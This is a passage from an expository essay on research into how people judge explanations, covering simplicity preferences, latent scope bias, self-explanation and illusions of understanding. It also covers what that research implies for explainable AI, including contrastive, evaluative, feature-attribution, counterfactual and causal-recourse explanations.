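| Diamond: H caused T and M | 3 | 1 | 83% |

If people wanted as few causes as possible, they would have preferred the first explanation in each pair. They had no clear preference in the chain, where both explanations have the same number of unexplained causes, but they had a strong preference in the diamond, where the numbers differ.

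The participants could have been reasoning about probability, since it would be a coincidence for two diseases to arise separately in the same alien. So in a second experiment, people saw 120 aliens and which diseases each one had. In the diamond, they still chose the shared cause more often than its frequency among those aliens justified, as if they had given it a probability of about 69 per cent beforehand. They did this whether the two explanations were equally common or separate origins were two or three times as common. In the chain, their choices followed the frequencies.

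A third experiment varied whether people explained the symptoms before or after recalling the aliens they had seen. When the evidence didn't favour the shared cause, people who had already chosen it exaggerated how often it had occurred more than people who recalled the aliens first. This is better evidence than Lombrozo's that committing to an explanation distorts memory, because the experimenters controlled the order. Roughly half the people recruited for these experiments failed checks on whether they had read the material carefully, but the main results held when Pacer and Lombrozo excluded fewer of them.

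People may have a practical reason to prefer one strong shared cause. If depression is behind both of Billy's problems, treating it may fix both, and knowing about it helps predict what else might go wrong. In the fourth experiment, separate origins were always twice as common as the shared cause, but people chose the shared cause more often when it produced the other two diseases more reliably. So "best" may partly mean most useful to know, even when another explanation is more probable.

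### When people prefer more causes

A simple explanation may leave out some of the facts. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, give the example of a plane crash. Either the landing system failed, or the wings and the engine both did. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent, the first explanation starts out 1,000 times as probable as the second. But suppose that black smoke came out of the engine before the crash. If a crash with smoke has a probability of 1 in 10,000 given a failed landing system, and is certain if the wings and engine failed, the odds become

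1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10

and the explanation with two failures is now ten times as probable as the other.

Johnson and colleagues argue that people use a rule of thumb for each half of this calculation, treating simplicity as a sign of a high prior and complexity as a sign of good fit. In their first study, one group judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one particular disease or two others. On a scale from −5 (the one disease) to 5 (the two diseases), the average answer was −2.19. Another group judged whether an elf with the one disease or an elf with the two was more likely to develop a particular pair of symptoms, and their average was 1.41.

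If that is right, simplicity should lose some of its appeal when causes don't always produce their effects, because fit is then uncertain. In the second study, people's average preference was −3.81 when the diseases always caused their symptoms, and between −3.00 and −2.48 when they only often did. People weren't responding to a real difference in fit, because the researchers had chosen the numbers so that the two explanations fitted about equally well. For example, one disease caused both symptoms 80 per cent of the time, while each of the other two caused its symptom 90 per cent of the time, so that together they produced both symptoms 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

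Participants also liked simple explanations less for social matters, such as teamwork in volleyball, than for physical ones, such as ultraviolet waves. That may be sensible if social events usually have more causes.

A later study found evidence against the idea that complexity suggests good fit. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) asked 233 people similar questions and got the opposite result. On average, people thought an alien with the single disease had an 81 per cent chance of developing both symptoms, compared with 66 per cent for an alien with the two diseases.

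Both answers can be reasonable, depending on what people assume. Suppose each disease produces each of its symptoms half the time. If the single disease produces its two symptoms together or not at all, it produces both 50 per cent of the time, while two unrelated diseases would do so only 25 per cent of the time. But if the single disease's symptoms are independent, the chance of both is 25 per cent whether there is one disease or two. In a follow-up, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found both patterns and traced part of the difference to wording that suggested different assumptions of this kind.

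The preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes combine. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, tested three arrangements of causes with 544 adults. People preferred one cause most strongly when the alternative was two causes that each explained a different effect, as in Treda's case. The preference was modest when the two causes had to act together to produce one effect. When either cause alone would have been enough to produce the effect, people preferred the explanation with both.

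Everyday questions are often about things that have several causes like this, each of which might be enough. On the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", people answer questions for non-experts. When 235 Americans rated 24 of these answers, the ones with more separate causes tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.64. Ratings correlated even more strongly, at 0.82, with how well the parts of an answer fit together. In a follow-up experiment, 90 people rated short explanations of things such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. One explanation was that the policy exempted rural families and ethnic minorities. Another was that people were living longer and that rich couples could afford the fines. A third combined the two. Across six questions, 75 of the 90 people gave the combined explanations higher average ratings than the shorter ones.

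A joined explanation is true only if both parts are, so it can't be more probable than either part alone, and this preference can't be for the explanation most likely to be true. But the raters didn't have to judge whether the causes were real. They may have assumed so and asked only whether the causes were enough to make the outcome unsurprising. That assumption is risky when explanations come from strangers. One of these explanations cited a fall in China's death rate, which had actually risen slightly.

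In the dissertation *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?*, Lim (2018) tried to reconcile the two sets of findings through *complexity matching*, the idea that people want an explanation to be about as complex as what it explains. People would then want a simple explanation for Treda's two symptoms and a complicated one for population growth. But raters liked the joined explanations even when these had more causes than the raters had said a good answer needed. Matching isn't a very good guide to truth either, since a single virus can cause a pandemic with thousands of different effects.

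### Effects that nobody has checked

Breadth is easy to defend when an explanation's predictions have been confirmed. But an explanation may also predict things that nobody has checked, and Sangeet Khemlani, Abigail Sussman and Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2011 that people tend to find an explanation less convincing when it makes such predictions.

Suppose a patient has a fever. One disease always causes a fever and nothing else. An equally common disease always causes a fever and low iron, and nobody has tested the patient's iron. Since both diseases always cause a fever, the patient is equally likely to have either. But people tend to favour the one that causes only a fever. Psychologists call this the *latent scope bias*.

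The preference would be correct if a test had shown normal iron. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people guess at the missing evidence, and they mention similar biases in judgments about social categories and other people's goals. It is reasonable to consider what a test would show, but a guess doesn't supply the missing evidence. The bias may also lead people to pass over the explanations that are easiest to check, because an explanation that predicts something unobserved gives them a way to test it.

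### Why people like simple explanations

If people use simplicity only to estimate probabilities they don't know, they should stop relying on it when they are told those probabilities. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo tested this by giving 233 new participants each explanation's prior and likelihood. After allowing for those figures, people still rated the simple explanation 13 points more probable than the complex one on a 100-point scale, and 24 points more satisfying. Among people who had to estimate the priors and likelihoods themselves, both gaps were about 28 points. Having the figures roughly halved simplicity's effect on probability ratings but made little difference to its effect on satisfaction, which suggests that people find simple explanations satisfying partly for reasons unrelated to how probable they are.

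But adults don't always show the preference. In *Occam's Rattle*, Bonawitz and Lombrozo used a toy with a light and a fan. A red chip turned on the light, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip turned on both. The experimenter knocked over a bag of chips as if by accident and said that one or two might have fallen into the toy. When both the light and the fan came on, the experimenter asked what had fallen in.

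With one blue chip, three red and three green in the bag, a blue chip was as probable as a red and a green together. Eight of 16 preschool children said that a blue chip had fallen in, and only one said a red and a green. When a red and a green together were six times as probable as a blue one, five children said blue and ten said red and green. But most adults said red and green in every condition, 52 out of 64 overall. They had watched the chips being counted into the container, so they knew how few were blue. Probabilities in this form may be easier to use than the frequencies of two alien diseases, which have to be multiplied.

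Recent work casts doubt on whether the number of causes is what matters. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, a preprint, reports that arithmetic mistakes biased people's estimates of priors towards the complex explanation. That conflicts with Lombrozo's view that the simple explanation starts with a higher prior. People sometimes overestimated the simple explanation's probability given the evidence, but this bias disappeared when the complex explanation was described in a way that was easier to understand, or when people had already seen several similar problems. The number of causes was the same throughout, so people may have preferred whichever explanation was easier to think about.

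People don't seem to rely on simplicity mainly to save effort when they judge explanations. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies, with 766 people in total, in which participants relied on simplicity more when their goal was to be accurate than when it was to be efficient. Most combined simplicity with information about probabilities, and those who used simplicity tended to be slower and more accurate. This doesn't prove that simplicity made them more accurate, since careful people may consider more factors of every kind.

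Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison propose that the preference for simplicity isn't specific to explanations. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes their seven experiments, in which 2,820 people compared simple and complex ways of producing an outcome. Some participants judged them as explanations of why the outcome had happened, and others as ways of making it happen. Both groups preferred the simple option when they weren't told how common or reliable the causes were. When they were told, the preference often shrank or reversed in both groups. People may therefore prefer simple explanations for the same reason that they prefer simple methods, such as recipes with few steps.

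That would account for why simple explanations are satisfying, but it gives no reason to believe them. An efficient way to start a fire isn't necessarily how a particular fire started.

### When simplicity is a good guide

Preferring fewer causes is most reasonable when the causes are rare and independent, the explanations fit the facts about equally well, and nobody knows how common each cause is. If every cause has the same probability *p*, one cause is 1/*p* times as probable as a particular pair. It is 1,000 times as probable if *p* is 1 in 1,000, but only twice as probable if *p* is one half.

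The advantage of a single-cause explanation can disappear if some causes are more common than others, as it did for Treda when the single disease was rare and the other two were common.

Multiplying by the probability of a second cause already lowers the probability of an explanation, so giving the single cause a bonus for simplicity penalises the pair twice. Lombrozo's students seem to have made this mistake. Similarly, a shared cause such as Billy's depression deserves extra credit if it makes two problems likely to coincide, but not if the figures already include how often they occur together.

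A different argument for simplicity applies to general theories. A complicated curve can pass close to every point on a graph by following random errors, and then predict new points badly, so statisticians penalise complicated models. But Lombrozo points out that such arguments are mostly about how many *kinds* of cause a theory should include, and may not apply to how many known diseases one patient has. Even with curves, people don't seem to follow the statisticians' advice. In experiments that Johnson and colleagues describe, people tended to choose curves that were too complicated, and believed that these passed closer to the points even when they didn't.

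## What explaining does to learning and understanding

People can find an explanation satisfying without learning anything from it. For causal explanations, it is useful to define *understanding* as the ability to answer new "what if" questions about an event or a device. In a flush toilet, for example, a float rises with the water in the tank and shuts the inlet valve. Someone who understands this can work out that the water will keep running if the float sticks at the bottom, even if nobody has told them so. The *sense of understanding* is only the feeling of having grasped something, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that this feeling often does not match what people actually understand. Researchers therefore have to test people's understanding, because asking them how well they understand something measures only the feeling.

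### Explaining to oneself

Students tend to learn more when they explain material to themselves as they study. Psychologists call this the *self-explanation effect*. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues observed that good students spent more time than poor ones explaining texts and examples to themselves. That might only mean that explaining is easier for students who already understand the material, so later studies told some students to explain and others not to. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016) describes one in which 8th-grade students read a text about the human circulatory system, either explaining it to themselves as they read or reading it twice. The explainers did better on a later test, although their explanations were often wrong. Chi's group suggested that putting a mistaken assumption into words makes it easier to notice and correct.

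Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, tested the more specific idea that explaining leads people to look for broad patterns. Participants studied eight robots, four "glorps" and four "drents". Six of the eight fitted an obvious rule, that glorps have square bodies and drents have round ones. All eight fitted a second rule, that glorps have pointy feet and drents have flat ones, but this was harder to spot because every robot had feet of a different shape.

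In each of three experiments, Williams and Lombrozo compared people who explained why each robot might be a glorp or a drent with people who did something else. The explainers received no feedback on their explanations.

| What the comparison group did | People in each group | Explainers who found the foot rule | Others who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described each robot | 75 | 26 | 6 |
| Thought aloud | 120 | 48 | 16 |
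| Studied freely | 60 | 17 | 8 |

The people who described the robots mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, so paying attention to the feet wasn't enough. The explainers also didn't just have a better idea of what the task was for, because everyone in the second and third experiments knew that they would have to classify new robots later. In the first experiment, however, the people who described the robots were better than the explainers at recognising most of them afterwards.

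In the free-study group, 23 of the 60 people said they had tried to explain the categories anyway. Five of these 23 found the foot rule, compared with three of the other 37. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because people who had found a rule may have been more likely to say afterwards that they had been explaining.

The foot rule helps people classify a new robot, but it doesn't tell them what would happen to a glorp if someone filed its feet flat. So these experiments show that explaining improves generalisation, which isn't quite the same as causal understanding. Two studies of children in Lombrozo's 2016 review come closer to showing causal understanding. In one, children aged three to six were more likely to learn how a new toy made a fan spin if they explained how it worked, but they didn't remember its irrelevant details any better. In the other, children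 aged three to five saw that a block which activated a machine had a part hidden inside it. They then chose which of two other blocks had the same part, one that looked identical but hadn't activated the machine or one that looked different but had. Children who had explained what each block did were more likely to choose the one that had activated the machine.

### How people can learn without new information

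The explainers in the robot experiments saw the same robots as everyone else, so it is puzzling that explaining taught them anything. Lombrozo, in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), proposes that explaining turns information people already have into a form they can use. Someone may know that today is Wednesday and that they shouldn't park in a certain car park on Wednesdays, but still drive there because they haven't put the two facts together. Similarly, the same number is easier to recognise as even or odd in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones.

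In the parking example, the conclusion follows from the two facts. A conclusion reached by explaining is less secure, because it also depends on which explanations people prefer. If people favour explanations with few unexplained causes, that preference works like an unstated premise that they may not know they hold, and what they learn is only as reliable as that premise. Lombrozo thinks evolution and experience should have made such preferences at least somewhat reliable, but doesn't claim that they guarantee the truth.

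The 2024 review also describes an experiment in which artificial agents trained on tasks that required causal and relational reasoning. Agents that learned to predict explanations of the tasks did better than both agents that trained without explanations and agents that received the explanations as input.

### When the pattern has exceptions

If explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should hinder them when the pattern is unreliable. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) tested this with 240 people, who learned to sort ten vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could always succeed by memorising the colours. The categories also followed a pattern, with Daxes suited to cold climates and Kezes to warm ones. For half the participants the pattern always held. For the others, two of the ten vehicles broke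 it, and the exceptions could change from one round to the next. Participants either explained each vehicle's category or thought aloud, and continued until they got all ten right or had completed 15 rounds.

When the pattern had exceptions, 52 per cent of the explainers never got all ten right, compared with 25 per cent of those who thought aloud. When it had none, the explainers were slightly faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With or without exceptions, explainers learned more about the climate features and less about the colours.

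In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. The comparison group knew they would have to explain each person's behaviour later, so both groups had reason to expect that an explanation existed. As before, explaining made no clear difference when the patterns, which involved age and personality, were reliable. When there were exceptions, explaining led to more mistakes, especially about the exceptions, and the explainers were still making more of these mistakes in the fifth and last round.

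The tasks put explainers at a disadvantage, because only memorising could give a perfect score. Outside the laboratory, a rule that is right eight times out of ten is often useful, and Williams and colleagues accept that ignoring exceptions can help people learn from noisy data. Ignoring them is more dangerous when the exceptions matter, as with a drug that helps most patients but harms a few. A study by Deanna Kuhn and Jonathan Katz suggests another risk for causal knowledge. Students who had explained causal claims were more likely afterwards to defend such claims by describing how the cause might work, and to ignore evidence about whether the cause and effect occurred together.

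Williams and Lombrozo (2013) found that explaining encourages people to use what they already know to judge how far a pattern extends. How people generalise is also related to the type of explanation they give. In two experiments published in 2014, Lombrozo and Gwynne told participants both how a feature of an organism or artefact came about and what it was for. People who explained the feature by its function were more likely to expect it in other things with the same function. The link between mechanistic explanations and expecting the feature in things with the same parts and processes was weaker. For example, someone who explains a flower's scent by saying that it attracts bees might expect a similar scent in other flowers that bees pollinate, while someone who explains it by the flower's chemistry might expect it in flowers with the same compounds.

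### The illusion of explanatory depth

Trying to explain something can also show people how little they know about it. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as the names of capital cities.

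One possible reason people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something is that they confuse knowing how to use it with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker usually wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. If participants first rate how well they can use a zip and later rate how well they can explain its teeth and slider, their ratings could fall even if the first rating was accurate. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, similarly argue that the ratings before and after explaining draw on different kinds of knowledge.

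Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three experiments that complicate the usual account. In the first, 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one of them and then rated all six again. Average ratings fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the device they had explained, and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the other five. Trying to explain one device, such as a zip, made people less sure that they understood unrelated ones, such as helicopters.

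The second experiment defined "understanding" from the start as being able to give a full causal explanation. It also added a group who copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining.

| Second experiment | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| The device people explained | 3.47 | 3.11 |
| The five devices they didn't explain | 3.47 | 3.03 |
| All six devices, for people who copied text | 3.56 | 3.37 |

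So about half of the fall in ratings occurred without any explaining. In the third experiment, which also covered snow, earthquakes, trade and immigration, ratings fell by 0.21 for the topic people explained, 0.42 for the other topics and 0.15 in the copying group. More people seem to have dropped out of the explaining groups than the copying groups, which makes the comparison less reliable. However, the effect was smaller in the experiment where the group sizes were more uneven.

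Explaining a zip can lower people's ratings of how well they understand snow, so they seem to be doing more than noticing particular gaps in their knowledge. They seem to conclude that they overrate their understanding more generally. This can be reasonable, because someone who discovers that they overrated their understanding of zips has some reason to doubt their other ratings too. But Meyers and colleagues didn't test what people knew, so the results can't show whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

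### Explanations that only sound informative

People who receive an explanation may never notice what they have missed, because they don't have to explain anything themselves. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that viewers are prone to this when they can follow what they see happening and assume they also understand the mechanism behind it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may think they know things they could easily look up or ask an AI about.

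Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more convincing. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to judge good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Some of the explanations included neuroscience that added almost nothing, such as saying that brain scans show activity in the frontal lobes, which doesn't explain why people make a particular mistake. Everyone could generally tell the good explanations from the bad ones, but non-experts judged the bad ones less harshly when they included neuroscience.

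Later studies found that psychological explanations seem better when they are longer, and also when they mention the brain. Explanations in other sciences likewise seemed better when they appealed to a more basic field, and irrelevant mathematics made readers think better of a scientific abstract. Lombrozo points out that trusting jargon isn't foolish in general, since people who use it often do know more. These studies are evidence about the sense of understanding, because they measured how good an explanation seemed. Researchers would have to test what people learned to show that the added neuroscience also left them knowing less.

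### Explaining one's own behaviour

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often infer the causes of their own behaviour, much as an outsider would, instead of observing them. In their best-known study, 52 people in a shop chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own responses in experiments tended to match the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation. They concluded that both groups were relying on shared beliefs about what influences people.

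Critics have questioned how much this shows. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that experimenters find many of these influences by comparing groups, while each participant sees only their own case. Someone who chose the stockings on the right couldn't know that most other people had avoided the left. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may not have directly caused the choices. If people compared the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless it seemed worse, they were choosing by quality, as they said. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that what people say while doing a task can be a much better guide to their thinking than their answers to "why" questions afterwards.

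The match between participants' explanations and outsiders' guesses isn't conclusive either, because the two would also match if participants remembered their reasons and outsiders guessed them correctly. The stockings study is good evidence that people can miss an influence on their choices and still explain those choices confidently, but much weaker evidence that they never know their own reasons. Someone who phones his mother to borrow money usually knows that's why he called.

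Lombrozo suggests that people can learn something even from an invented reason. A child may check inside their shoes before putting them on simply because their parents do. If someone asks why, the child may say that they are looking for spiders, although they were only copying. By inventing this reason, the child has learned something true and useful about shoes if the parents do check for spiders, but something false if the parents check for small stones.

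## From human explanation to the design of AI explanations

Premise 5 is that explanations meant for people should fit the way people explain. Tim Miller offers designers advice on what a system should tell its users, and Robert Hoffman and his colleagues offer advice on what users can find out for themselves. Researchers still build on both, for example in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), although Miller has since moved closer to Hoffman's view.

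### What to tell the user

Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle". A good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user asks how the program counted eight legs, it highlights them in the picture. If the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that nearly all the eight-legged animals in its training pictures had the label "spider".

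The answer about legs follows Miller's advice closely. It addresses the user's contrast, picks one difference out of several, and cites a feature of the animal instead of a percentage. The user can also ask further questions, and the program tracks what it has already told them.

Users make this harder because they often just ask "why?". The program can't treat that question as "why a spider rather than not a spider?", since a full answer would have to list every cause of the label. It has to ask for the foil or guess it, perhaps from what the user would normally expect. Miller thinks the foil is worth finding because it shows which part of the system the user doesn't understand. Few lay users could turn the whole chain of causes inside the program into an explanation, even though displaying it would be easier.

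Miller also suggests giving a system a second, simpler model of its own decisions, used only to explain them. Because this model may be only approximate, its explanations can follow all of Miller's advice about form without being *faithful*, the term researchers use for explanations that cite what actually produced the system's output. Suppose most of the spiders in the training pictures were sitting on webs, and the program relies on the webs. If an explanation from the second model cites legs instead, it is contrastive, short and causal in form, but false.

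### Letting users explore

In Hoffman and colleagues' view, the user should be able to test whether the program relies on webs. They argue that no sentence or image is an explanation in itself, because explaining is an activity, usually with questions from both sides. Someone surprised by a wrong label might suspect the web, paint it out of the picture and see whether the label changes. That is an intervention, so it gives much better evidence about the cause than a plausible sentence would.

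Hoffman and colleagues complain that most explanations in AI cover single outputs and don't help people learn a system's limits. They recommend tools that let users discover when the system works well, when it works badly and why, and share what they find.

The experiments on learning give this some support, since people often learn more when they explain things to themselves. But explaining can also lead people to trust a broad pattern and overlook its exceptions, and with an AI system the exceptions may be the dangerous cases. Users also can't test a hypothesis they haven't thought of. Sharing discoveries helps, because one user may suspect that the system is responding to webs when the others have only considered the number of legs.

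### Evidence instead of recommendations

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always gives an answer and then defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. At a talk, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster.

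Most decision aids work as Bluster does, in a style that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". Contrastive explanations don't solve this. If a tool diagnoses melanoma and a doctor asks why it isn't basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, the answer will contain only reasons against basal cell carcinoma. A doctor who suspects that the tool is wrong also needs the reasons for basal cell carcinoma. Miller accepted in the earlier survey that a convincing explanation could sometimes be better than a more likely one, but objects in the 2023 paper that contrastive explanations are designed to persuade.

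Miller's alternative is *evaluative AI*, in which the user chooses a hypothesis and the system provides evidence for and against it. In one example, the system considers seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion and highlights three likely ones. The doctor chooses to examine basal cell carcinoma. The lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at the other diagnoses before deciding.

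*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin-cancer images. It measures support by the *weight of evidence*, which is commonly defined as

log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The result is positive if the evidence E is more probable when the hypothesis H is true than when it is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of melanomas have recently changed colour, compared with 20 per cent of other lesions. The ratio is 3, so such a change triples the odds of melanoma. If the odds were 1 to 9, they become 1 to 3, and the probability rises from 10 to 25 per cent. This applies Bayes' rule, with the doctor supplying the prior odds, and does not favour a hypothesis for being simple or elegant.

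*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test in which this approach improved people's decisions. But weighing evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and Miller accepts that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. The approach is meant for important decisions that people have time to think about, so it wouldn't suit thousands of routine ones. Highlighting three diagnoses out of seven also brings back the problem of the bad lot, because the right one may be among the other four.

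### The output and the world

Evaluative AI also changes what is being explained. Miller points out that explainable AI usually tries to explain the system's diagnosis, and the hypotheses are about how the system reached it. But a doctor mainly wants to explain the patient's symptoms, and the hypotheses are diseases.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explainable AI by default explains the model and not the world, and that people often present patterns inside a model as if they explained real events. For example, a program that forecasts storms may rely heavily on a barometer. A drop in the reading would then explain why the program predicted a storm, but not why the storm happened.

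A loan application raises at least three questions. They differ in what one would have to change, in which result one would look at, or in both:

| Question | What one would have to change | What one would look at |
|---|---|---|
| What made the system refuse? | The figures on the form | The system's decision |
| How can the applicant get a loan next time? | The applicant's circumstances, including whatever changes as a result | The system's decision |
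| What makes people repay? | The applicant's circumstances, including whatever changes as a result | Whether they repay |

One of the most common tools in explainable AI is *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. *CAS* (2026) points out that popular methods of this kind divide up the quantity

f(x) − f_base

where f(x) is the model's prediction for this person and f_base is a reference prediction, such as the average. Someone who wants to know what an action would achieve needs a different quantity:

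E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x]

This is the expected difference in the outcome Y between taking the action (a₁) and not taking it (a₀), for people with features x.

A loan example in *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows how much this matters. A lender approves an application if income plus five times savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, so the lender refuses. In the paper's simulated population, the average income was $100,000 and average savings were $30,000, which gives a score of 250,000, or 50,000 more than the applicant's. The simplest attribution assigns 25,000 of this gap to income and 25,000 to savings.

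That is correct, but the applicant probably wants to know why the lender refused rather than approved, not how they compare with the average. Compared with someone who has the same income and just qualifies with $30,000 in savings, the applicant is 25,000 short, all because of savings. The reference works like a foil, except that the developer usually chooses it. The scores don't tell the applicant how to get a loan, because they leave out the effect a higher income would have on savings. They also don't show what makes people repay. Borrowing $5,000 from a relative would raise the applicant's savings to $30,000 and get the loan approved, but it wouldn't make the loan easier to repay.

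Recent technical work makes the same point more generally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that most attribution methods calculate associations, which count as causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. *FADO* (2026) uses five small causal models to show how attributions from SHAP, a widely used method, can differ from the true effects of interventions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found in 93,510 comparisons that models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, often gave importance to different features even when their predictions were equivalent.

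Two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, so attributions that disagree may both be right about their own model. They are much less useful to someone who wants to know what matters in the world. A lender that chooses between equally accurate models is also choosing which reasons it will give its customers.

### The nearest input with a different result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed *counterfactual explanations*, which state a small change to the input that would have changed the system's output. In their example, an applicant refused a loan with an income of £30,000 learns that they would have got it with an income of £45,000. The applicant doesn't have to understand how the model works.

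To find one, a program looks for the input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real input, y′ is the desired output and f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the real input. The program increases λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. This tends to produce short explanations, because it favours changing only a few features.

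In the loan example, the applicant needs another 25,000 points. If nothing else changes, an income of $100,000 would be enough, and so would savings of $30,000. Which of these is "nearest" depends on how one compares a dollar of income with a dollar of savings. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that the scales of different features rarely correspond in any meaningful way.

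The choice of distance can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, and looked for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. A distance that ignored the features' scales gave one strong student a previous grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. The distance they recommend left that student's grade average at 3.7 and changed only the entrance exam score.

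They left out any causal model because accurate ones are hard to build and applicants don't always need one. For example, if the lender typed $75,000 by mistake and the applicant really earns $100,000, correcting the form changes only that number, so the simple calculation is exactly right.

### What the applicant would have to do

It is different if the applicant has to earn the extra money. Karimi and colleagues assume that people save 30 per cent of their income, so each extra dollar of income adds 30 cents to savings. In their structural causal model, I is income, S is savings and U stands for everything else that affects savings:

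S = 0.3 × I + U

They then work out what a rise in income would do:

1. Find U from the facts. The applicant has $25,000 in savings, and 30 per cent of their income is $22,500, so U is $2,500.
2. Intervene on income by setting it to $85,000, and keep U the same.
3. Calculate savings again: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

The new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is just enough. A $10,000 raise is therefore sufficient, although $25,000 had seemed necessary. Each extra dollar of income adds one point directly and another 1.5 points through savings, so the raise needed is 25,000 / 2.5 = $10,000.

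Karimi and colleagues therefore look for the actions that would change the decision with the least effort, instead of the nearest input. They also tried this on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man whom the model classed as a risky customer, the nearest counterfactual would have required a six-year wait. Their method suggested that he wait one year and ask for $800 less. For 50 such people, the older methods recommended actions that took on average 39 per cent more effort with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another.

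Ignoring causes can also produce advice that doesn't work. If the lender also favors applicants who have stayed in the same job, an applicant who changes jobs to earn $100,000 may still not qualify.

But causal advice can fail if the causal model is wrong. If the applicant gets the $10,000 raise and spends all of it, their savings stay at $25,000 and their score is 85,000 + 125,000 = 210,000, so the lender refuses again. The lender could also refuse if they reapply before they have had time to save. The advice to reach $100,000 is safer, though it may ask for more than necessary. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known, and *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach to this problem. The most useful advice for applicants would state its assumption, for example that $85,000 is enough if they also save $3,000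 of the raise.

### Convincing and accurate explanations

The most serious objection to premise 5 is that people can find an explanation satisfying when it is false. They often prefer an explanation with one cause when an explanation with two is more probable, and adding irrelevant neuroscience to a bad explanation makes it seem better. A company that designs explanations to please its users could exploit these tendencies without meaning to.

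*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports on a system for spotting fake reviews. Participants described narrative explanations as structured, coherent and human-like, but found a version that highlighted parts of the review opaque and seemingly arbitrary. The paper warns that a faithful explanation may be unusable, and that a friendly story may have little to do with what the model did. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), by contrast, suggests that a causal narrative may be better for people who like narratives, even if it isn't the most accurate description of the model.

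A good approach is to settle the content of an explanation first and then adapt the wording to the user, as *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* also recommends. The system can then omit details without inventing any. The program that sorts spiders could mention only the web and still be truthful, but it couldn't mention legs just because people find them more convincing.

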